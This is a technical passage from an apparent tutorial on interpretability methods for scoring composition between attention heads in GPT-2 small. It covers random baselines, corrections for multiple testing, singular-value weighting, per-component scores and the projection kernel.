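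The two explanations predict different averages for the squared scores over all pairs. Low effective rank changes the spread of the squared scores but not their average, which should stay near 1/d, where d is the width of the model. Avoidance should push the average below 1/d. This is easy to test because it requires only the scores and d.

The remark may also be an artefact of the software error. It appears beside the diagram that the faulty library produced, and Olah doesn't revisit it in the correction. For random matrices with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the reordered product has a norm about 3.5 times smaller than the correct one. If the team computed the random baseline and the denominators without the faulty shortcut, ordinary heads would have come out far below random for that reason alone. If the shortcut affected everything, the remark compares heads with random matrices on whatever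 the faulty code measured, and has little bearing on the score as defined. Either way, it would be unwise to rely much on the remark until someone repeats the comparison with correct code.

### Four baselines and what each holds fixed

Researchers can estimate the score chance alone would give by using random matrices or random rotations, but these methods rely on different definitions of chance. Researchers can also compare the score of a pair of heads with scores from the same model before training or from other pairs in the trained model.

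| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Shape-matched | the shapes of the weight matrices | singular values and directions |
| Random rotation | both heads' singular values | the directions of one head relative to the other |
| Untrained checkpoint | the architecture and the method of initialisation | everything that training changes |
| Other head pairs | the trained model as a whole | which two heads form the pair |

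One can build a **shape-matched** baseline by drawing the 64 × 768 factors at random and multiplying them, or by drawing the 768 × 768 product directly. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses the second method for a different weight-based score, which measures whether a head's OV matrix implements a given relation between tokens. For each layer, it draws as many random matrices as the layer has heads, from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the layer's real OV matrices. In five of six models, no random matrix passed the test for a relation. In GPT-2 XL, the sixth, 5 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

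Random matrices with independent entries would make a poor baseline for composition scores, though they are a sensible check on whether the method finds relations where there are none. A 768 × 768 matrix of this kind has full rank and an effective rank of about 384, which no head in GPT-2 small can approach. The scores between two such matrices have a standard deviation of only about 0.00003, so nearly every real pair of heads would differ significantly from them. Matching the standard deviation of the entries doesn't help, because the composition score ignores overall scale.

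The **random-rotation** baseline fixes the problem by using each head's own singular values, but it assumes that the writer's output could have pointed anywhere in the residual stream. Trained models use some directions heavily, such as those that carry the token embeddings. Two heads that both use these directions will score above the baseline. The reader in such a pair does respond to the writer, but it may respond just as much to dozens of other heads.

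**Untrained checkpoint.** Models usually start from weights with independent random entries, which makes the untrained model a sample from the shape-matched baseline. Its scores are close to 1/√d, and its effective ranks are high compared with those that training may produce. Its advantage is that one can follow the same pair of heads through training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition scores this way in a two-layer model where two first-layer heads become previous-token heads and two second-layer heads become induction heads. In later stages of training, the induction heads' scores with some other first-layer heads fall.

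This fits the idea that training separates heads whose composition isn't useful. But a fall in the score late in training could also undo an earlier rise, and only a final score below the starting level would mean that the heads are less aligned than chance would predict. Training also changes the singular values, so a change in a pair's score can reflect changes in both alignment and effective rank.

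**Other head pairs.** Ranking a pair against other pairs in the same model controls for whatever all the heads share, including the heavily used directions. Keeping the reader fixed and varying only the writer makes the comparison stricter. However, the comparison group contains real composition. If a reader used every earlier head equally, none would stand out, and a researcher who relied on this baseline alone would wrongly conclude that the reader composes with nothing.

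The right baseline depends on the claim. Random rotation is the right comparison for showing that a pair's alignment is no accident of orientation. Other writers to the same reader are a better comparison if the claim is that the reader depends on this writer in particular. A pair that stands out against both baselines is a much stronger candidate than one that stands out only against random rotation.

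### Testing thousands of pairs at once

A full analysis of GPT-2 small involves 28,512 scores. If all the heads had random orientations and a researcher treated every p-value below 5% as significant, about 1,400 scores would qualify by chance. Using a fixed cutoff on the score itself does not solve this problem, because the number of scores that pass by chance depends on the effective ranks. With a cutoff of 0.05, about 4,700 scores would pass if all effective ranks were 1, about 400 if they were 4, and none if they were 64.

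The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each score needs a p-value below 0.05/28,512, or about 1 in 570,000. The score that a pair must then reach depends heavily on its effective ranks:

- about 0.038 if both are 64;
- about 0.068 if both are 4, with equal singular values;
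- about 0.17 if both are 1.

A single cutoff is therefore right for a whole model only if all its heads have similar effective ranks. For example, a diagram of the 20 highest scores will tend to include pairs of low effective rank that scored high by chance, because the distributions of chance scores for these pairs have the longest upper tails.

The Bonferroni correction remains valid even though the tests are not independent (each head belongs to many pairs), but it can be too strict. It is also hard to use with simulation, because estimating a p-value of 1 in 570,000 takes millions of rotations per pair. An alternative is to rotate all the writers at random, convert every score into a p-value for its own pair, and record only the smallest p-value in the whole model. After a thousand repetitions, the 5th percentile of the recorded p-values serves as the threshold. This method accounts for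 the dependence between pairs. Without the conversion to p-values, the pairs with low effective rank would set the threshold for all the others.

Researchers willing to accept some false positives can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs they report. This suits an exploratory search whose results someone will test by running the model, because missing a connection may then be worse than running a wasted experiment.

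The number of tests to correct for depends on how the researcher found the pair. Someone who has already identified one previous-token head and one induction head from their attention patterns, and predicts K-composition between them, makes one test. Someone who knows the induction head and searches the heads of, say, six earlier layers for the one that writes what it reads makes 72. Someone who notices a bright line in a diagram of the whole model has in effect made all 28,512 tests, even if they follow up only that line.

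Comparing a pair's score with those of other pairs has a different limitation. A reader in the seventh layer has only 72 possible writers, so even the highest score is only the top 1 in 72, which isn't rare enough to pass a correction for thousands of tests. The ranking is useful for choosing which writers to examine first, but other evidence is needed to show that the choice was right.

### How far trained heads are from random subspaces

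All of these corrections assume that the baseline describes heads that don't interact. Yamagiwa and colleagues provide some evidence on whether random orientation describes such heads in GPT-2 small. They computed the projection kernel for many pairs of heads, separately for each of the 16 ways to pair one of the earlier head's four weight matrices with one of the later head's. They then compared each distribution of values with the normal distribution for random subspaces (mean 5.33, standard deviation 0.11), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

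The divergence was large for nine pairings:

- the earlier head's output matrix with the later head's query, key or value matrix;
- each type of matrix with its own type, such as queries with queries;
- queries with keys, and keys with queries.

The first group corresponds to the three kinds of composition, so its result is consistent with heads communicating through these routes. The other groups show that a departure from random subspaces doesn't prove composition. The pairing of queries with queries had the largest divergence of all 16, even though no information flows from one head's query matrix to another's. Two heads can overlap there because they look for similar things. The divergence alone also doesn't show whether the kernels are higher than random, lower, or only more spread out.

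For the same-type pairings, averages were computed after folding, which merges layer normalisation's learned scale into the weights. The mean kernel over all pairs of heads was 7.71, compared with 5.33 for random subspaces, and the mean composition score was 0.05, compared with about 0.036 for random rotations. In the distribution for random subspaces, a kernel of 7.71 would be about 22 standard deviations above the mean. When the average pair is this far from random, a significant difference from random does not distinguish one pair from other pairs. These pairings do not involve composition, so the figures for writers and readers may differ, but they show how much trained heads can share for other reasons.

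The remaining seven pairings had small divergences. The smallest was for the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's output matrix, where nothing can pass from the later head to the earlier one while the model processes a text. Even for this pairing, the spread of the kernels visibly differed from that of random subspaces.

Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests that use the random distribution as the null hypothesis. They use this distribution as a common reference for comparing the 16 pairings, and say that a direct test of differences between pairings would need a baseline derived from the observed weight matrices. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve this problem, because it limits the false positives that would occur if the heads had random orientations, and that hypothesis is implausible however strict the threshold is.

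## Why a few large singular values can decide the score

A comparison with chance can show that two heads line up better than randomly oriented heads would, but not how many of their directions line up. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines, with weights set by the heads' singular values. These weights can be so unequal that a single pair of directions determines the score.

### The squared score as a sum over pairs of directions

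Let R be the reader's matrix and W the writer's, for whichever kind of composition is at issue. The singular value decomposition turns each into a sum of rank-1 matrices, one per singular value:

R = Σ_i σ_i(R) a_i v_iᵀ and W = Σ_j σ_j(W) u_j b_jᵀ.

The writer writes to the residual stream along the directions u_j, and the reader reads from it along the directions v_i. The b_j are the writer's own input directions, and the a_i are the reader's output directions. Multiplying the two sums gives

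RW = Σ_ij σ_i(R) σ_j(W) (v_i · u_j) a_i b_jᵀ.

The a_i are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the b_j. The matrices a_i b_jᵀ therefore behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the squared norm of the product is the sum of the squared coefficients:

‖RW‖_F² = Σ_ij σ_i(R)² σ_j(W)² (v_i · u_j)².

Dividing by the two squared norms gives the formula from the previous section, score² = Σ_ij p_i q_j c_ij². Here p_i and q_j are the directions' shares of squared norm, and c_ij is v_i · u_j.

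For two heads in GPT-2 small, this sum has 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms. A term is large only if both directions have a large share of their head's squared norm and point the same way. Two perfectly aligned directions with shares of 1% each add 0.0001 to the squared score, the same amount as two directions with shares of 10% each and a cosine of only 0.1.

### Three pairs of heads compared

In each of three imaginary pairs of heads, both heads have 64 directions and the same singular values. Each direction of one head is either identical to one of the other head's directions or perpendicular to all of them.

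| Singular values of each head | Directions shared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| one of 10 and 63 of 1 | only the one with singular value 10 | 0.61 |
| 64 equal values | all 64 | 0.125 |
| 64 equal values | one | 0.016 |

In the first row, each head has a squared norm of 100 + 63 = 163, and its largest direction accounts for 100/163 of that, or 61%. Only one of the 4,096 terms is nonzero. It equals 0.61 × 0.61, and the score is its square root, 0.61. The second row is the close match from the section on computing the score. If those heads share only one direction, the only nonzero term is 1/64 × 1/64, and the score is 1/64, or about 0.016.

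Heads that share one direction in 64 can thus score almost five times as high as heads that share all 64. The lowest score in the table is less than half the chance value of 0.036, because randomly oriented heads overlap slightly in many directions, while the heads with this score are exactly perpendicular in all but one.

When each head has one large singular value, the other 63 directions barely affect the score. If the heads share all 64 directions, in the same order, instead of only the large one, the score rises from 0.613 to 0.615. If they share the 63 small directions but not the large one, the score is 0.049. Even when the heads read and write exactly the same 64-dimensional space, the score can be only 0.10 if each head's large direction coincides with a small direction of the other.

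Real heads are less extreme, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found a similar concentration among high-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small. For the five highest-scoring pairs of each kind of composition, they sorted the 4,096 terms by size. In many of these pairs, only roughly the first 10 to 100 terms were large, and the rest were almost negligible. If singular values were equal and directions random, the 100 largest terms would make up only about 17% of the sum. But one would expect to find pairs with a few dominant terms at the top of the ranking, so typical pairs may be less concentrated.

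### The highest score a pair can reach

No rotation of either head could raise the score of 0.125 in the second row, because the singular values set a limit.

To find the limit, extend both sets of directions to complete sets of 768. The squared cosines then form a table in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Such a table is always an average of tables that pair each row with exactly one column, so the weighted sum is highest for one of these pairings. The best pairing matches the reader's largest share with the writer's largest, the second with the second, and so on. The maximum is therefore

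highest possible score² = Σ_i p_i q_i.

If both heads have the same singular values, this sum is Σ p_i², which is 1 divided by their effective rank. The highest possible score is the square root of this sum, which is 0.125 for an effective rank of 64, 0.5 for an effective rank of 4, and 1 for an effective rank of 1. A score of 0.12 is close to the maximum for heads with an effective rank of 64 but far below it for heads with an effective rank of 4.

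Whether this is a fault depends on what a score of 1 should mean. Lieberum (2022), in *Thoughts on Formalizing Composition*, starts from three conditions that a measure of composition might satisfy:

1. The score is 1 exactly when the reader sends no nonzero output of the writer to zero.
2. The score is 0 exactly when the reader sends every output of the writer to zero.
3. The score changes smoothly and increases with the overlap.

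A simple candidate is the fraction of the writer's output dimensions that the reader does not send to zero. It meets the first two conditions, but it changes in jumps, and Lieberum rejects it as too coarse for learned weights. In GPT-2 small, for example, a reader sends 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero, and a writer uses 64. Since 704 + 64 = 768, these two subspaces normally share only the zero vector, so almost every pair would score 1, even if the reader shrinks the writer's outputs to nearly nothing.

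The standard composition score satisfies the second condition but not the first. If the reader's matrix were the identity, the reader would pass on everything the writer produces, but the score would be only 1/√768, or about 0.036. The score is this low because it divides by the reader's whole norm, including the part from directions the writer doesn't use.

### A tighter denominator

Lieberum describes an alternative that he credits to Nick Turner and Jack Strand. It divides by the largest norm that the product could have, given the two sets of singular values:

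adjusted score = ‖RW‖_F / √(Σ_i σ_i(R)² σ_i(W)²).

Both sets of singular values run from the largest down. This denominator is never larger than the usual one, and the adjusted score equals the standard score divided by the highest score the pair could reach. (Where Lieberum works out the norm for two heads with identical directions, his formula sums over all pairs i and j. It should sum only over i, since directions with different numbers are perpendicular. The double sum would give the usual denominator again.)

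The adjusted score is 1 if the heads share all their directions and rank them in the same order. When the singular values are all different, no other arrangement can reach 1. Lieberum couldn't show this, but it follows because moving any part of a squared cosine from a correctly ordered pairing to another one lowers the sum. When the singular values are equal, the order doesn't matter, so two heads with 64 equal values score 1 if they share the same 64-dimensional space.

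| Singular values of each head | Directions shared | Standard score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 equal values | all 64 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 64 equal values | one | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| one of 10 and 63 of 1 | all 64, in the same order | 0.615 | 1 |
| one of 10 and 63 of 1 | only the large one | 0.613 | 0.997 |
| one of 10 and 63 of 1 | only the 63 small ones | 0.049 | 0.079 |

With the adjustment, a pair that matches in every direction scores 1, whatever its singular values are. But large singular values still dominate the score. A pair that shares only its one large direction scores 0.997, almost the same as a pair that matches in every direction.

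The adjustment also changes the score expected by chance. Under random rotation, the standard score has a root-mean-square of 0.036 for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small. The root-mean-square of the adjusted score is 0.29 if both heads have 64 equal singular values, but only 0.059 if both have one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1. A ranking by adjusted score will therefore favour pairs of high effective rank even if nothing connects them. P-values from random rotation stay the same, because rotation doesn't change a pair's denominator. The adjusted score is useful for judging how close a pair comes to its own maximum, but less useful for finding which pairs are connected.

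### Scoring one singular direction at a time

One can instead score each of the writer's directions separately. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) did this in *Talking Heads* after trying the standard score on GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' experiments had shown that certain heads interact, but these pairs did not reliably score higher than a pair with a random head.

The procedure takes three steps:

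1. Decompose the writer's OV matrix into its 64 rank-1 components, σ_j u_j b_jᵀ.
2. Put one component at a time in place of W in the composition score, and keep the reader's full matrix.
3. Look for components that score much higher than the others.

Each component contains one direction, so its singular value appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The squared score of component j is

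s_j² = Σ_i p_i c_ij²,

and the squared score of the whole pair is

score² = Σ_j q_j s_j².

The whole-matrix score is therefore an average over the components, weighted by the writer's shares, so it can miss a strong connection. Suppose one component scores 0.3 and the other 63 are at the chance level of 0.036. If the writer's singular values are all equal, the whole-matrix score is 0.052. If the strong component has a singular value of 1 and another component has one of 10, as in the earlier example, the whole-matrix score is 0.043, which is easy to overlook in a model with thousands of pairs.

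The best component always scores at least as high as the whole matrix, because an average can't exceed its largest member. A component scoring higher than the whole matrix is therefore not evidence of a connection. The relevant measure is how far its score exceeds those of the writer's other components.

Component scores have two weaknesses. They don't account for how strongly the writer writes in each direction, so a component with a singular value near zero can score as high as the component with the largest singular value while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. They also still depend on the reader's singular values, unless one decomposes the reader too. The score of two components is then the absolute value of the cosine between them.

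The second weakness is that when two singular values are equal, infinitely many pairs of singular directions are valid for them. If the values are merely close, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle. A connection that runs through one direction in the stream may then appear as two or more weaker components. Lieberum argues that a measure of composition should not depend on which of these equivalent pairs the software returns. Unlike the score of an individual component, the whole-matrix score meets this requirement.

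### What the components revealed in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues tested one known connection for each kind of composition, all from the circuit that completes sentences about people such as Mary and John. They number layers, heads and components from 0, so 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8, and 8.6.2 is that head's component with the third-largest singular value.

Through Q-composition, four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) affect the query of head 9.9, a mover head that copies names into the model's prediction. They make it attend less to the name that occurs twice, so that it copies the other one. In all four, one or two components dominated the connection. The clearest reported example is component 8.6.2, whose composition score with 9.9 was 5 standard deviations above the average for the components of head 8.6.

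Head 3.0 detects repeated tokens and passes this information to the inhibition heads through V-composition. Two of its components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far above the rest. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

No component stood out in the K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This exception is important because the pair is the standard example of composition. A likely reason is that the previous-token head has to record which of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens came before, and one or two directions can't easily hold that much information. An inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid. If this explanation is right, component scores work best for connections that carry simple signals, and the lack of an outlier isn't evidence that two heads are unconnected.

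To test whether the components matter when the model runs, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of an inhibition head to zero and changed nothing else. They measured how much more head 9.9 attends to the name it should copy than to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although it had little effect in head 7.3. These reductions are modest, but each comes from deleting one direction in one of four heads that do similar work.

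They also tried the reverse and kept only one component in each inhibition head. The difference in attention fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components that composed most strongly, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. The directions in which these heads can write most strongly thus contributed almost nothing to this task.

To find out what the signal means, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction of 8.10.1 and varied its length and sign. At one extreme, head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other it avoided the second, regardless of which was the right answer. The component therefore carries a name's position rather than the name itself. Intervening on other components or randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

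Interventions on a single direction can be misleading because they may activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore copied the contents of the inhibition channel between sentences that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and reversed its answer in 35% of cases. In other researchers' earlier work, a direction optimised for this task removed 111.5% of the preference and reversed the answer in 45.1% of cases. The directions read from the weights thus came fairly close to the best result from a search using data.

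The evidence for finding new connections this way is weaker. Merullo and colleagues started from 7.9.6, the component that dominates inhibition head 7.9, and scored the heads that might write to it or read from it. Heads from the known circuit stood out more clearly than they did with whole-matrix scores. But the team judged this by eye and already knew that 7.9.6 was important. Scoring every component of every pair in GPT-2 small would produce 608,256 scores for each kind of composition, and many would be high by chance.

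Merullo and colleagues also searched for unknown connections to head 9.9. Component 8.3.0 scored higher than any component of any other head, yet removing it changed the difference in attention by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 may affect head 9.9 in other texts. It attends to nouns that fit the current verb, giving likely objects about 35% of its attention on average and unlikely ones about 5%. But when they added a large multiple of the 8.3.0 direction to the stream, head 9.9's attention to the tokens that head 8.3 had picked out rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently. The highest component score for a reader therefore doesn't identify the writer that matters most in a given task.

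### Do singular vectors match features?

Scoring components assumes that the singular directions correspond to features, which are directions the model uses to represent particular concepts or pieces of information. The singular value decomposition produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, including a random one, so it would return 64 components even if none of them matched a feature.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies this in a small artificial model whose features can be observed directly. The model represents each token as a sum of features and learns to recover the features from that sum. It also has an attention head that must learn to attend when one chosen feature is present at the current position and another at the attended position. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, training aligned the two chosen features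 with the first pair of singular vectors of the head's QK matrix and made all other features perpendicular to them. In a larger run, the head had to detect 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, and all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, point out that if a head has to give a high attention score to vectors x and y, the most efficient rank-1 matrix of a given norm is a multiple of x yᵀ, whose singular vectors point along x and y. Franco and colleagues prove that the singular vectors match the features exactly if the head detects a single pair of features and the features as a whole are spread evenly over all directions. The match is approximate if the features overlap only slightly.

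When a head needs more features than it has dimensions, the features can't all have their own singular vectors. In the artificial model, some features shared directions in this case, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

In real language models, the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. An attention score is a sum of 64 terms, one for each pair of singular vectors. If these vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the score. They compared the score of the attended token with the average score of the other tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. In Pythia-160M, an open model with many saved training checkpoints, one to four terms typically accounted for this difference by the end of training in the heads they studied.

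The count alone is weak evidence because the method takes the largest positive terms until they add up to the total, and lets the remaining positive and negative terms cancel. About five terms would also be enough for 64 random terms with a mean of zero whose total is one standard deviation above zero. The stronger evidence comes from a control in which Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, and therefore the rank. The concentration that had developed during training disappeared, so neither low rank nor a few large singular values can explain it.

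These results make it plausible that singular vectors of QK matrices often match features, but they do not identify the features in a real model. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that many features share. Their study also covers only QK matrices, whereas Merullo and colleagues decomposed the writer's OV matrix. A head may read features along individual singular vectors of its QK matrix but write each feature as a combination of several singular vectors of its OV matrix. For Q- and K-composition, the evidence therefore supports decomposing the reader more than decomposing the writer.

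### Do large singular values deserve their weight?

One argument for the standard score is that large singular values mark what a head writes most strongly. If the writer's inputs are spread equally over all directions, its average squared output along u_j is proportional to σ_j². In the example with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, 61% of the writer's squared output lies along a single direction. A reader that responds to this direction receives most of the writer's output, so a high score is correct. Counting all 64 directions equally would give directions that carry very little of the output as much weight as this one.

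But the inputs of real heads are not spread equally across directions. When the writer's averaged input is x̄, it adds σ_j (b_j · x̄) along u_j, so its output depends on the size of the input along b_j as well as on the singular value. If inputs are typically a tenth as large along b_1 as along the other input directions, a singular value of 10 only offsets this, and the writer writes no more along u_1 than along the other output directions. The score would still give this direction 61% of the writer's weight.

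Even a direction that inputs use heavily may carry no information. If the writer adds the same vector at every position, that vector shifts the reader's attention scores for all keys by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. The K-composition score can still be high, because its norm includes this direction.

Experiments support the objection. None of the components that Merullo and colleagues linked to a known function (3.0.1, 3.0.2, 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1) has the largest singular value in its head. In some of the heads that Franco and colleagues examined in Pythia-160M, the largest contributions to attention came from pairs of singular vectors with some of the smallest singular values.

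But nearly all of this evidence comes from one type of sentence. Franco and Crovella found that the singular directions a head relies on depend on the input. In GPT-2 small, head 8.6 consistently used about six directions when it attended strongly to one token in these sentences, and a completely different set when it did not. A large singular direction that does nothing in a sentence about Mary and John may matter in other text. The experiments show that singular values are a poor guide to what a head does in a particular task, but not that its largest directions are unimportant overall.

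The defence holds only as far as its assumption about the inputs does. That assumption can't be confirmed from the two heads' weights, but the weights can be used to check how much depends on it. If the largest of the 4,096 terms supplies most of a pair's squared score, the evidence for composition rests on one direction that the writer writes and the reader reads. A researcher can run the model on ordinary text to measure how much the writer adds along that direction and whether the amount varies from token to token.

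## Measuring the overlap of subspaces instead

Singular values may be a poor guide to what a head does, so one option is to leave them out of the score. Yamagiwa and colleagues do this with the projection kernel, a measure from Ham and Lee (2008). It compares the directions the writer can write to with those the reader can read from, regardless of how strongly either head uses them. It therefore requires only the writer's W_O and one of the reader's W_Q, W_K or W_V.

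### Principal angles

The columns of the writer's W_O span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Everything the head can write lies in this subspace, apart from a constant bias. The rows of the reader's W_Q span another 64-dimensional subspace, and only the stream's component in that subspace affects the reader's queries.

The two subspaces can be compared by the principal angles between them. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is found in the same way, except that each new vector must be perpendicular to the one already chosen from its subspace. The process ends after 64 steps, when neither subspace has any perpendicular directions left.

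For example, two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share at least a line, so θ₁ is 0. θ₂ is the ordinary angle between the planes, such as the 90° between a wall and the floor.

We can compute the principal angles from one matrix product instead of searching for them. Let U be a 768 × 64 matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the writer's subspace, and let U′ be the same for the reader. Every unit vector in the writer's subspace has the form Ug, and every unit vector in the reader's subspace has the form U′g′, where g and g′ are unit vectors with 64 entries. The dot product of the two is gᵀ(UᵀU′)g′, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of the 64 × 64 matrix UᵀU′. Each further step of the search gives the next singular value, so the singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles.

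*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) scores the match between heads using only the best-aligned pair of unit vectors, although it reports similar results for an average. For large subspaces, this score needs a high baseline because there are so many directions to choose from. Random-matrix theory puts the first cosine for two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space at about 0.54, an angle of 57°. The first angle also gives no information about the other 63.

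### The projection kernel

The projection kernel uses all the angles. With m as the head dimension, it is

cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_m.

It is 0 if every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and m if the subspaces are identical. Since the cosines are the singular values of UᵀU′, the kernel is also the squared Frobenius norm of that matrix, so there is no need to work out the angles:

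1. Compute U from the writer's W_O, for example with a QR or singular value decomposition.
2. Compute U′ in the same way from the transpose of the reader's W_Q, W_K or W_V.
3. Multiply Uᵀ by U′ and add up the squares of the 4,096 entries.

The choice of basis makes no difference, because a different set of perpendicular unit vectors for the same subspace only rotates UᵀU′. GPT-2 small has 576 such weight matrices, four per head, and we can reuse each matrix's basis in every comparison that involves it.

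If the two subspaces are built from a common set of perpendicular directions, the kernel is the number of directions they share. For the three imaginary pairs of heads from the previous section, whose composition scores were 0.61, 0.125 and 0.016, the kernel is 1, 64 and 1.

Learned subspaces rarely share directions exactly, so in practice the kernel is not a literal count of shared dimensions. A kernel of 8 could mean that two heads share 8 dimensions and are perpendicular in the rest, or that all 64 principal angles are about 69°. You need the individual angles to distinguish these cases.

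### The kernel as a composition score

The projection kernel is the composition score applied to a different pair of matrices. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects a vector onto the writer's subspace, which means that it keeps the part of the vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. P′ = U′U′ᵀ does the same for the reader's subspace. Each has m singular values of 1 and no other nonzero ones, so

‖P‖_F² = ‖P′‖_F² = m.

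Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so PP = P and P′P′ = P′. Projection matrices are also symmetric. The squared norm of their product is therefore

‖P′P‖_F² = trace(P P′ P′ P) = trace(P P′) = ‖UᵀU′‖_F²,

which is the kernel. Dividing by the two squared norms gives a squared composition score of kernel/m², so

kernel = (m × composition score of P′ and P)².

The same relationship appears in the sum for the squared composition score, Σ_ij p_i q_j c_ij². The kernel, Σ_ij c_ij², gives each squared cosine a weight of 1 instead of p_i q_j, the product of the shares of squared norm. If all heads had 64 equal singular values, the two measures would rank every pair of heads identically.

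Yamagiwa and colleagues report that the two measures rank pairs of heads similarly overall in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 depending on the kind of composition. But among pairs in the top 3% by at least one measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19. Selection explains part of this drop, because a pair with a middling score on one measure is included only if it scores high on the other. The choice of measure still matters a great deal, because researchers mostly look at the highest-scoring pairs.

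### The terms behind the highest values

Yamagiwa and colleagues also sorted the kernel's 4,096 terms for the five pairs with the highest kernels in each kind of composition. These terms declined more gradually than those of the pairs with the highest composition scores.

Four of the 15 pairs with the highest composition scores had a slower decline than the others. Two were K-composition pairs that involved heads 6.9 and 5.11, and two were V-composition pairs that involved heads 4.3 and 6.0. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute the slower decline to more even singular values in the middle layers. The singular values are less even for QK matrices in the early layers and for OV matrices in the late layers. The formulas predict this effect, since the squared composition score approaches a rescaled kernel as the singular values become equal.

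The comparison uses different pairs of heads for each measure, so it doesn't show how the two measures compare on the same pair. A gradual decline also doesn't prove that two heads share many directions, because the individual terms depend on how the singular vectors are oriented within each subspace. Suppose two heads share exactly one direction, and this direction is an equal mixture of all 64 singular vectors of each head. Every cosine c_ij is then 1/64, and the kernel, which equals 1, is a sum of 4,096 equal terms. The terms don't decline at all, even though the heads share only one dimension. The principal angles show this clearly, because one cosine is 1 and the other 63 are 0.

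### Rewriting a head without changing the model

Yamagiwa and colleagues also test a simpler score, which applies the norm ratio directly to the two matrices that meet in the residual stream. For Q-composition, it is

‖W′_Q W_O‖_F / (‖W′_Q‖_F ‖W_O‖_F),

with W′_K or W′_V in place of W′_Q for the other two kinds. The full composition score also includes the writer's W_V and, for Q-composition, the reader's W_K.

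Unlike the other two measures, the simpler score has the defect that it can differ between two sets of weights for the same model. The model computes the same function if W_O is replaced by W_O G and W_V by G⁻¹W_V, where G is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix. If the head has a value bias, that must be multiplied by G⁻¹ too.

- **The model** stays the same, because G cancels in the OV matrix: (W_O G)(G⁻¹W_V) = W_O W_V.
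- **The composition score** stays the same, because it uses W_O and W_V only through their product.
- **The projection kernel** stays the same. Every column of W_O G is a combination of columns of W_O, and since W_O = (W_O G)G⁻¹, the reverse also holds. The two matrices therefore span the same subspace.
- **The simpler score** generally changes, because it contains W_O G without the G⁻¹ that would cancel it. It is safe only from special choices of G, such as rotations and uniform rescalings.

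The change can be large. Let the head dimension be 2, and let the columns of W_O be two perpendicular unit vectors. One row of the reader's W′_Q equals the first of these vectors, and the other row is a unit vector perpendicular to both. The product W′_Q W_O then has norm 1, and each factor has norm √2, so the simpler score is 0.5. The score rises to 0.70 if G multiplies the first column of W_O by 10, and falls to 0.07 if G divides that column by 10. The kernel is 1 in all three cases because the heads share exactly one direction.

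The same problem arises on the reader's side, because W_Q and W_K can be rewritten together without changing the QK matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a similar problem with ranking heads by gradient size. The ranking can change when a head's queries are scaled up and its keys are scaled down by the same factor.

Some newer architectures allow fewer rewritings. *Same Function, Different Gradients* explains that rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, rule out many rewritings of W_Q and W_K but none of W_V and W_O. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that when several query heads share one value matrix, the same G must apply to all their output matrices. It also notes that rounding can make the rewritten weights give slightly different results, although the algebra is exact.

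Fixing one version of each head would remove the ambiguity. Choosing G so that the columns of W_O G are perpendicular unit vectors, and doing the same for the reader, turns the simpler score into √kernel/m. Another natural choice is the balanced version, in which W_O and W_V have the same singular values. A penalty on the sum of squared weights during training would favour this version. With the balanced version, the simpler score would weight directions in proportion to their singular values in the QK and OV matrices, a compromise between the kernel's equal weights and the composition score's squared singular values. Yamagiwa and colleagues apply the simpler score to the trained factors without fixing a version, so its results depend partly on which version training produced.

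Like the composition score, the kernel doesn't change when the residual stream is rotated, but it can change when the stream is stretched, even if the reader's weights compensate exactly. Suppose a writer writes along (1, 1) in a two-dimensional stream and a reader reads along (1, 0). The kernel is 0.5. If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold, the writer writes along (1, 10) and the reader still reads along (1, 0). The reader receives the same number as before, but the kernel falls to about 0.01.

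### What the kernel leaves out

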